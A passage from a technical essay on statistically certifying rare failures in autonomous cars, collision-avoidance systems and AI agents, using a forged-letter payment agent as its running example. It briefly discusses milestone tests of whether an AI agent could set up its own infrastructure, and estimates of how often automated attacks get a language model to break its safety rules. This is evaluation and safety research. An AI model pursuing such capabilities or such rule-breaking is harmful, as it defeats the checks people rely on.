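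Now suppose staged tests have made the payment company 90% confident that its agent fails in at most 1 redirection in 100,000. The company then needs 755 clean cases to reach 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 bound, which would take about 75 years instead of 300. The 30 clean cases it has raise its confidence from 90% to 90.3%. They would be enough only if it had started at 94.9%, and then nearly all the confidence would come from the staged tests. The mathematics is sound, but I think the main limit of the approach for rare decisions is that the certificate mostly reflects the prior belief.

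The method can also require more evidence than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles to support a claim that took 5 billion under RAND's approach. The log also needs enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even when assessors tried to use such records cautiously, their conclusions could be dangerously optimistic. A payment log that marks a decision only as "wrong" has the same defect, because it doesn't separate refusing a genuine letter from accepting a forged one, which costs far more.

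### Gradual release, and updates that void the record

If testing can't supply enough evidence, a company could release the system anyway and collect evidence in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only use at scale can settle how safe a car is, but nobody can justify such use until that question is settled. The paper proposes combining testing before release with sound engineering, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture.

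Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The developer starts with limited use and works out a conservative lower bound on the chance that the system gets through the next period without a failure. As the system runs longer without failing, the bound rises and the developer can expand its use.

A slow start would limit the damage to the payment company but would not help it gather evidence faster. It could let the agent redirect only small suppliers' payments, but it would still get at most ten cases a year. Sharing records with other companies would be faster. If 1,000 similar companies used the same agent, they would see 10,000 requests a year and could collect 2,995 in under four months. That works only if the letters each company receives are similar. Any flaw in the agent would also expose all 1,000 companies.

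Every count also starts from a system that stays the same, while developers update theirs constantly. On the strictest view, which Littlewood considered for repaired software, each update sets the record back to zero. Zhao and colleagues work out how much of the old record a developer can keep. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. The miles that the new version must drive then depend on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse:

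- With complete certainty, it needs no further miles.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor's strong belief in the safety goal applied only to the old version. A very long clean record for the old version can increase the number of miles the new version has to drive. Such a record strengthens the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, and ruling that out takes more miles.

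A change of surroundings raises the same problem as an update. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car with a record from autumn and winter that will now drive in spring and summer. This paper, too, relies on a belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old. That belief would be hard to defend for a payment agent facing thieves who study each version.

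### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's fleet has driven nearly as far as RAND's calculation requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

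Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. Bias in the comparison is a more reasonable worry, since the company does the analysis itself, but it uses federally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. One peer-reviewed study covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. Another peer-reviewed study, led by the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of police reports and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims over 3.8 million miles.

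The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures don't show that the cars drive more safely than a careful person. The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only cities that get almost no snow.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At RAND's rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 5.2% chance of having none, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of 95% confidence. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so in July they passed the 275 million miles needed to reach 95% with no deaths. But the company does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. It also advises against comparing its cars with a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place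 to place.

This could change fairly soon. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles assumed cars only 20% better than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below RAND's benchmark, about 580 million miles would give the company an 87% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the benchmark by any amount. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

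By then, its cars will be running different software. Waymo pools all releases in its figures, on the grounds that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Human drivers in these areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three a new release needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. The fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months, and few releases are likely to stay unchanged for that long.

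The record is also weak evidence about any single rare situation. Waymo lists nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, while the human benchmark predicts 13. Those numbers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about two-thirds below the human rate to a third above it. The fleet has probably met a hazard that arises once in 100 million miles about three times. Even if the cars handled all three encounters safely, that would show only that they fail in at most 63% of such encounters. Crash totals can also miss repeated failures, such as passing a stopped school bus, which is counted only if the car hits someone.

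### Forty failed attempts at a four-step task

In the examples so far, each trial has been a complete decision. When a harm takes several steps, testers can learn more by testing each step separately. Developers do this to check whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and let it try several times. In these tests the agent's success is the harm, so a clean record is one in which every attempt fails.

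Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a record proves about an agent that keeps trying. They apply their method to a published test in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within a given number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

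The answer depends on what a failure erases:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty tests certify up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185.
- If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same tests certify only 10.

The case where all four milestones are equally hard shows why. The forty clean tests are then consistent with a success probability of up to 8.8% at each milestone. An agent that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that is about 6 in 100,000 starting at any given attempt. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of having them exceeds 1% after eleven attempts. Testers would need roughly 750 clean tests instead of 40 to certify such an agent for 169 attempts.

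The payment company could use this result when it designs its defences. A thief might have to get a forged letter accepted, pass a check by phone, change the contact address and then get a payment released. The thief must start again if the agent cancels the entire request at the first failed check. But if the agent keeps the earlier approvals on file, the thief can work on one step at a time, and the company can certify the agent for far fewer attempts from the same test results.

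All the counts of letters, miles and milestones in this section assume that the system behaves after testing as it did during testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that at every milestone, and after any history of earlier attempts, the chance of success in real use is no higher than it was in the test. Their tests cannot check this assumption, and it fails if the attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose one thief in ten has stolen a supplier's real letterhead and passes all four checks with it, while the others never pass any. A test that draws a new thief for each attempt would find a 10% success rate at each check. Multiplying those rates suggests that 1 thief in 10,000 passes all four, but 1 in 10 does.

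## Does conformal prediction protect the rare cases?

The bounds so far estimate how often an existing agent fails. In conformal prediction, the company chooses the error rate first. The agent then gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set is made wide enough to miss the right answer no more often than the chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. Its basic guarantee requires only that the data be exchangeable, so they need not be independent.

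### From scores to answer sets

Suppose the agent labels each incoming request as genuine, mistaken or forged, and the company wants the set to contain the right label 99% of the time. The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. The agent's model gives each label a probability. The label's score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means that the label fits badly.
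2. The company takes 999 past requests that it did not use for training and whose right labels it knows. It works out the score of the right label for each one.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 990th smallest as its threshold. In general, for n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new request, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

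If the threshold is 0.97, the set contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 3%. For a request that the model rates as 98% likely to be genuine, 1.5% mistaken and 0.5% forged, the set contains only "genuine". For one rated 60% genuine, 5% mistaken and 35% forged, it contains all three labels, so the company can't use it to rule any of them out.

To prove this, we rank the score of the new request's right label together with the 999 old scores. If the requests are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The set misses the right label only if the new score lands in one of the top ten places, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance of happening. Ties can only make misses rarer.

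This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor model makes the sets larger but doesn't cause more misses. Without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method isn't wasteful. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked the guarantee on a simulated robot that had to use noisy sensors to find two regions. Over 500 repetitions with a 95% target, the coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

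The 99% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new requests. A company calibrates only once, so its own coverage may be higher or lower. With 999 independent calibration cases, coverage falls between about 98.4% and 99.5% nine times out of ten. To be 95% confident of at least 99% coverage, the company can use the fifth-highest score as its threshold instead of the tenth-highest. This gives a PAC bound, which requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

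### An average that leaves a group out

Coverage of 99% is an average guarantee, so it does not limit where the misses fall. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of requests and the prediction sets never contain the right label for it. Average coverage is still 99% if the sets contain the right label for just under 99.5% of the other requests. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients on average but for none under 25.

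This can easily happen because common cases supply nearly all the scores that determine the threshold. If the model is confidently wrong about a rare kind of case, the right label's score will be above a threshold that suits the other cases. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) reports that standard methods tend to cover common classes more often than required and rare classes less often than required.

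### Why no method covers every letter

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without further assumptions, the obvious remedy of guaranteeing 99% coverage for each letter, given its full contents, requires uselessly large sets. The result applies when no exact description of a case has a positive chance of recurring, which is a reasonable idealisation of letters with their own wording, dates and amounts.

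Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by comparing two nearly identical worlds. Suppose a method has 99% coverage for every letter, whatever the distribution of letters and labels. For any letter, we can imagine a second world in which this exact letter arrives with a tiny probability ε and is always forged. The guarantee holds there too, so the set for this letter must contain "forged" at least 99% of the time. But a log of n cases from the second world looks the same as one from the first, except with a probability of at most nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the set must also contain "forged" at least 99% of the time in the first world.

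The same argument works for "genuine" and "mistaken", so the set contains all three labels at least 97% of the time. If the answer is a number with no upper or lower limit, the average width of the set is infinite. The company would do equally well if it ignored its data and returned every possible answer 99% of the time and none the rest of the time.

The theorem also rules out a method that gives narrow sets when the real distribution is simple and wide ones only when it is strange. A method that has to be right for every possible distribution is uninformative for all of them. Avoiding this requires an assumption, for example that similar letters tend to have the same right label.

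*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same limit from classical statistics. For each candidate label, a conformal method tests whether the new letter with that label could belong to the same exchangeable sequence as the past cases, and it puts the labels that pass in the prediction set. Coverage of 99% means the test rejects the right label at most 1% of the time. The size of the set depends on the test's power, which is how often it rejects wrong labels.

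Case-specific coverage requires the test to allow for any relation between this one letter and its label, including a label chosen completely at random. The test therefore can't distinguish a random label from a legitimate one, and a theorem published in 1955 implies that it rejects a random label at most 1% of the time. So the set keeps, on average, at least 99% of all possible labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues also give a short proof of the known result that any method with 99% average coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal method with some choice of score. So the company can't solve the problem by buying a rival product with the same guarantee.

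Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that coverage hold within every group above a minimum size, however the group is defined. A crude way to cover 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of cases is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Misses then amount to at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it.

They then proved that no method can produce sets that are essentially narrower on average. When every description is unique, some group will consist largely of cases that narrower sets would miss, and the guarantee must hold for that group too. To get 99% coverage in every group as rare as the merger letters, which make up 1 decision in 100,000, the crude method can allow only 1 miss in 10,000,000 decisions. The company would need ten years of decisions with known right answers to get a finite threshold, and that threshold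 would be the highest score among them.

### Calibrating each kind on its own

The impossibility no longer applies if the company chooses a limited number of groups before it looks at the calibration data, then runs the four steps separately in each group. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the same proof gives every group its own guarantee.

The drawback is that only a group's own cases count toward its threshold. With thirty merger letters and a 99% target, the threshold would have to be the 31st-lowest score (31 × 0.99, rounded up). There are only thirty scores, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set always contains every label. The highest coverage that thirty letters can support with a finite threshold is 30/31, or 96.8%. Even then, the threshold is the highest of the thirty scores, so one odd letter can determine it.

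The 96.8% is an average over many companies that each calibrate on thirty letters of their own, which is why it seems better than the earlier result. One in twenty of those companies would get coverage below 90.5%, and this matches the earlier finding that thirty clean cases could not rule out a failure rate of 9.5%. The table gives the fewest letters that allow a finite threshold under each reading, assuming ten letters a year.

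| Coverage of merger letters | Letters needed on average over calibrations | Letters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 (about 1 year) | 29 (3 years) |
| 95% | 19 (2 years) | 59 (6 years) |
| 99% | 99 (10 years) | 299 (30 years) |
| 99.9% | 999 (100 years) | 2,995 (300 years) |

The company can also group cases by their true label. It doesn't know the label of a new letter, so it tries each possible label in turn and compares the letter's score for that label only with the scores of past letters that turned out to have it. If all thirty merger letters were genuine, there are no forged letters to compare with, so "forged" stays in every set. The agent could then never rule out a forgery by itself, however low the probability of forgery its model gave.

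This result counts in favor of conformal prediction. A language model may rate a letter 99.9% genuine without any indication that it has never processed a forged one. The conformal set reveals this gap, so the company could send such letters to a person. However, it reveals gaps only in groups that someone thought to define. If the company calibrates all its requests together, the same letter may get a set containing only "genuine".

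Groups often overlap, since a letter can be both foreign and sent by email. Barber and colleagues calibrate every group separately and give each case the widest set from any group it belongs to. Dividing the cases into the smallest pieces that don't overlap would instead spread thirty letters over many pieces. Their method works as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the data. If the groups can pick out every possible subset of almost any 2n + 2 cases, where n is the sample size, the crude method is again essentially the best available.

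Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu point out in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) that the widest set can be much too large when some groups are harder to predict than others. They use an additional sample to learn a single rule that does nearly as well in each group as that group's own rule. The extra error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases in the group. For thirty cases, 1/√30 is about 18%, before including a logarithmic factor that depends on the number of groups.

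A more flexible approach, which Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed, replaces groups with weights. The company chooses a class of weighting functions, each of which makes some kinds of case count for more and others for less. The guarantee then holds, up to an error term, for every mix of cases that those weights can produce. A group is the special case in which its members have weight 1 and all other cases have weight 0. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, lets the threshold vary with the features of the case and shows that the coverage falls short of the target by at most a constant times

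√(α(1 − α) × d × ln n / m),

where d is the number of dimensions of the class, n is the number of calibration cases and m is how many of them the group is expected to contain. Take a 99% target, 3,000,000 logged decisions and thirty merger letters. Even with d = 1 and the constant set to 1, the possible shortfall is 7 percentage points, seven times the permitted miss rate.

Botanists face this trade-off when software identifies plants from photographs, because most species appear in few pictures. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) explain that existing methods produce either small sets that often omit rare species or extremely large sets. They tested compromises on two image collections, with 1,081 and 8,142 classes. One compromise aims for high macro-coverage, an average that counts rare and common classes equally. *Conformal Prediction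 with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* later provided a guarantee for macro-coverage.

Macro-coverage improves on the ordinary average by giving a rare species as much influence as a common one. But it is still an average, so if the payment company achieved 99% macro-coverage over its 10,000 kinds of rare case, 100 of those kinds could have no coverage.

### Limiting losses instead of misses

Coverage treats all misses alike, but a wrong redirection costs far more than a late payment. Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of the miss rate. It needs a setting λ that makes the agent more cautious, such as the probability of "genuine" that it requires before it redirects payments. More caution must never increase the loss in any case, the most cautious setting must always meet the target, and no loss may exceed a cap B. The company chooses the least cautious λ at which

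(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the target.

The formula uses B, the cap on the loss, in place of the unknown loss in the new case. With thirty letters and a cap of $500,000, B adds $500,000/31 to the average, so the company can't certify an average loss below about $16,100 per request, even if the agent lost nothing on all thirty. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests loses an average of $50 per request. To certify that figure, the company would need 9,999 letters, which would take a thousand years to collect.

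*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the rule uses the same B for every setting, although a cautious setting may be unable to lose that much. Suppose a business rule made the strictest settings redirect one payment at a time, so that at most $40,000 was at stake. Using that limit for those settings would lower the minimum from $16,100 to about $1,300, a larger reduction than a decade of additional letters would bring.

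A cap also leaves out the part of any loss that exceeds it. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses, one wrong redirection in 1,000 costs $100 million, which brings the average loss to about $110,000 per request. If the company counts every loss above $500,000 as $500,000, the average falls to about $10,500, and the calculation leaves out more than 90% of the expected harm. If it raises the cap to $100 million, the lowest average loss it can certify with thirty letters is $3.2 million per request.

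*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method so that companies can limit the average of their worst losses, say the worst 5%. The losses must still be exchangeable, and a more cautious setting must still never increase them.

That last condition often fails for agents that act. Holding back a genuine request can lead to late fees or a lost supplier, so a stricter setting may increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the agent may have to be more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition matters only because it makes the procedure stable, so other stable procedures can have a guarantee too.

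### Errors larger than any on record

Flood defences and bank reserves need very high coverage, and the law sometimes requires it. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, deal with permitted miss rates below 1/(n + 1), for which the ordinary threshold is infinite. They fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the highest calibration scores and extend it beyond the data. If a share s of the scores lies above some high level u, the estimated threshold for a miss rate α is

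u + (σ/ξ) × ((s/α)^ξ − 1),

where σ is the scale of the excesses over u and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. Because this estimate can be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval. For 99.9% coverage, they could take a 99.95% confidence interval for the score that 99.95% of cases stay below. In forecasts of river flow, their intervals improved on the standard ones, which were either uninformative or missed too many high flows.

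The guarantee now depends on the curve as well as on exchangeability. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples, and only under certain assumptions. The extrapolation is also sensitive to ξ. Going from the top tenth of scores to the top thousandth adds 4.6σ if ξ is close to 0 and 18σ if it is 0.5. The company has thirty letters, so the top tenth is three scores, too few to tell which value is right. A river has decades of daily measurements, and large floods plausibly continue the pattern of smaller ones. There is less reason to think that a new kind of fraud continues the pattern of old ones.

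### When the mix of cases changes

Exchangeability fails if the cases that the agent meets after calibration differ from those before. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced in 2019, corrects for one type of change. Some kinds of case become more common and others less, while the right answer for any given description stays as likely as before. Each calibration score gets a weight w, the ratio of the new probability of such a case to the old one. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out the formula. The new case x also gets a share of the weight,

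w(x) / (sum of the calibration weights + w(x)),

and the method places this share at an infinite score, since the new case's true score is unknown. If the share exceeds the permitted miss rate, the set contains every answer.

Weighting can't create evidence about rare cases. Suppose the company wants to use its whole log to certify an agent that will handle only merger letters. Every other decision gets weight 0, and the thirty letters get equal weights. The new letter's share is then 1/31, so the limit is again 96.8%. Smaller shifts also reduce the effective amount of data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one type of case becomes 21 times as common. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

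The standard guarantee assumes that the company knows the weights exactly, which it rarely does. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound the actual risk when the weights are estimated. Their bounds depend on the error in the weights and on how much the relation between descriptions and answers has changed. However, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that in large samples, weights estimated partly from the calibration cases can give a less variable result than the true weights.

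For account redirection, the greater problem is that the right answer for a given description can change. If thieves start copying genuine merger letters word for word and altering only the account number, a description that used to indicate a genuine letter may now fit a forgery. The old scores then reflect a relation between descriptions and right answers that no longer holds, and no choice of weights can correct them.

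## Can simulation supply the cases that real use does not?

Thirty real letters are too few for any of the methods so far to give a tight bound, but the company can also test a copy of the agent on letters that a program generates. At one minute per letter, one copy would handle 525,600 a year instead of ten. Carmakers do the same with simulated traffic, and aircraft engineers with simulated encounters in the air.

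### The cost of plain repetition

The simplest procedure, called plain Monte Carlo, draws cases at random in the proportions that the company expects in real use. Suppose the agent fails on each letter with probability p, and N independent runs produce k failures. The estimate k/N has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

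Estimating p with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however small p is. The expected number of failures in N runs is pN, so if p is one in a million, 100 failures would take about 100 million runs. That would take one copy of the agent 190 years, or 1,000 copies ten weeks. Even then, about a third of such tests would be off by more than 10%. Getting within 10% in 95% of tests takes about 384 million runs.

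Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that plain sampling is almost certain to have a large relative error when the expected number of failures is close to zero, because the estimate is usually zero.

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the failure rate, which takes fewer runs than estimating the rate itself. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure bound the rate at one in a million with 95% confidence, and 1,000 copies of the agent could finish them in 50 hours. Brute force is therefore practical for software that reads letters. It is much less practical when each run is a long simulated drive, or when the target is one in a billion.

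### Making rare letters common

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each case gets a weight,

w = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test,

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by N.

Suppose 1 letter in 10,000 is a skilled forgery on the supplier's real letterhead. The agent accepts 1 in 20 of these and makes no other mistakes, so its true failure rate is 5 in a million. A plain test of 10,000 letters has a 95% chance of containing no failures.

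Now suppose the company makes half of the 10,000 letters skilled forgeries. Each forgery has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The agent accepts about 250 of the 5,000 forgeries, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again 5 in a million. Its relative error is about 6%, and a plain test would need about 51 million letters to match that precision.

The best possible sampler would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it naturally occurs, and its estimate of the failure probability would have no error. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that building this sampler requires already knowing that probability. In practice, engineers have to guess where the failures are.

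### Six steps of one in ten

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, looks for the dangerous cases as it goes along. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the probability of "genuine" that the agent gave to a forged letter. A failure probability of one in a million then becomes a product of six steps of one in ten:

1. The company runs the agent on 20,000 random forgeries and finds the score that a tenth of them exceed.
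2. It keeps that tenth and makes small random changes to each letter. It rejects any change that takes the score back below the threshold, and it accepts the rest at rates that preserve the natural proportions of letters. This continues until there are 20,000 letters above the threshold.
3. It finds the score that a tenth of these letters exceed, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches outright failure.

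Six levels take 120,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the letters at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 5%. The actual error is larger because many letters are variations on the same few originals. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for a probability of 1 in 100,000, with about 100,000 runs instead of 10 million.

The method works only if the score rises gradually as a case gets closer to failure. Yang and colleagues note that many failures of AI agents have no such score. For example, an agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and there is no obvious way to measure how close it came.

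### Near misses in the air

Mid-air collisions are so rare that engineers can't judge a collision-avoidance system by waiting for them. They tested ACAS X, a family of systems developed to replace the collision warnings in today's airliners, on simulated encounters instead. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used US radar records to build encounter models, which are statistical models of how aircraft approach each other, turn and climb. Engineers drew encounters from these models, simulated each one with and without ACAS X, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

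The ratio of the two counts is called the risk ratio. It's less sensitive to errors in the model than either count alone. If real encounters are twice as frequent as the model assumes, both counts are half what they should be, but the ratio is still right. An error in the mix of encounters doesn't cancel this way.

Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) improved estimates of aircraft collision risk with the cross-entropy method, which builds a sampler automatically. It simulates a batch of encounters, fits a new sampling distribution to those that came closest to a collision, and repeats.

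Researchers also used ACAS X to develop adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings, such as sensor noise and the movements of the other aircraft. Its reward goes up when it causes a collision and down for each improbable event it uses. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions through fairly ordinary events. Engineers can then study these collisions and fix the system.

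However, finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen. If the same search found a forged letter that fools the payment agent, the company would know that such a failure is possible, but not whether letters like it would arrive once a year or once in a million years. The probability of that one letter is a lower limit on the total failure rate, but it is usually too small to be useful, because countless other letters may also work. A search that finds nothing doesn't provide an upper limit, since the algorithm may have missed some failures.

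### Simulated traffic

In 2023, Feng and co-authors reported in *Nature* that they could test driverless cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with plain simulation. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments, then weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

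Much of the later research tries to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed 17 papers on testing cars in which a single learned system handles everything from camera images to steering. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, but as the review describes them, only one of those also estimates how often the car fails. It uses subset simulation on traffic patterns learned from real car-following data. Practitioners at a large carmaker told the reviewers they already use similar techniques, but that the number of parameters in a traffic scenario is a serious obstacle.

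Failing a critical scenario doesn't always reveal a fault in the software. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most methods for generating these scenarios ignore what a vehicle can physically do. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a test places a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead and leaves no room to swerve, the car will hit it however good its software is.

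A method from 2026 does produce a certificate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first use a statistical model to learn roughly where the failures are. They then draw a share α of the test cases from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. Because of the ordinary share, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

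m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where m is the average weighted failure and V is its variance across the runs.

They tested the bound on cruise control and on a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. In 100 million plain runs, the drone's estimated failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the standard bound from plain sampling.

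That's an improvement, but these failures are not very rare. If a test produces no failures, the first two terms are zero. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term is about 17/N, nearly six times the 3/N given by the rule of three. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would then take 17 million runs without a failure instead of 3 million. The method is useful when targeted tests produce many failures with small weights and the acceptable failure rate is fairly high.

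### Rare outputs of language models

Language models usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to a list of probabilities. A request that gets a harmless answer thousands of times can therefore get a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely such harmful answers are. The method samples answers from altered, unsafe versions of a model and weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. Yang and colleagues report that this reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs that occur about once in 10,000 answers.

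To build the altered model, that approach needs examples of the failure. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement with iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to make an event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty matters because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the copy gives each of 50 tokens a probability that is 10% too high, the probability of the whole answer is too high by a factor of about 117.

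They tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They mostly chose simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, so that they could compute the true probability precisely from the model's token probabilities and compare the estimates with it. The table gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. All its results are for the smaller model, and the first row is an average over ten events.

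| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving in computing, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears in a 50-token text | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens appear in a given order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens appear in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
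| Three tokens appear in a given order | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | None: costs over twice as much |

The savings are largest for very rare, simple events. They shrink when an event can happen in several ways, and a realistic failure, such as an agent gaining new permissions and then deleting data, can happen in many ways. A factor of ten is also a wide margin of error for a certificate, because an event with an estimated probability of 1 in 10 million may have a true probability of 1 in a million.

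Wang and colleagues adapted subset simulation instead. They replaced the hand-written score with one learned from labelled examples, which measures how close a case is, in a model's internal representation, to known failures. In a test on software that reads handwritten digits, the true error rate under small distortions of the images was about 4.03 in 1,000. Their estimates ranged from 4.02 to 4.03, while traditional subset simulation gave 9.6. But plain sampling needs only about 25,000 runs to estimate a rate that high with a 10% error, so the experiment tests the method's accuracy without showing how many runs it could save.

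They then estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. Their estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Automated attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, and failures were rare in this test only because the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as 1 in 1,000. When they switched to another style of attack, the estimate was off by about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new style.

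Their guarantee also limits only overestimation. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability it targets. A certifier worries more about an estimate that is too low.

### Failures that the sampler never reaches

Suppose the payment agent has a second flaw that nobody suspects. It misreads 1 in 100,000 of the letters that are not skilled forgeries, perhaps those that contain two account numbers. This raises its true failure rate from 5 in a million to 15 in a million. The company's importance-sampling test contains only 5,000 letters that are not skilled forgeries, so it has a 95% chance of missing the second flaw. If it does, the company will report a rate of 5 in a million with an apparent error of 6%, although the true rate is three times as high.

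In most of the remaining tests, one misread letter appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to 205 in a million. As with heavy-tailed losses, the average over many tests is right, but nearly every individual test gives a figure that is too low, with no sign of the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) treats this hidden underestimation as more dangerous than the imprecision of a badly chosen sampler.

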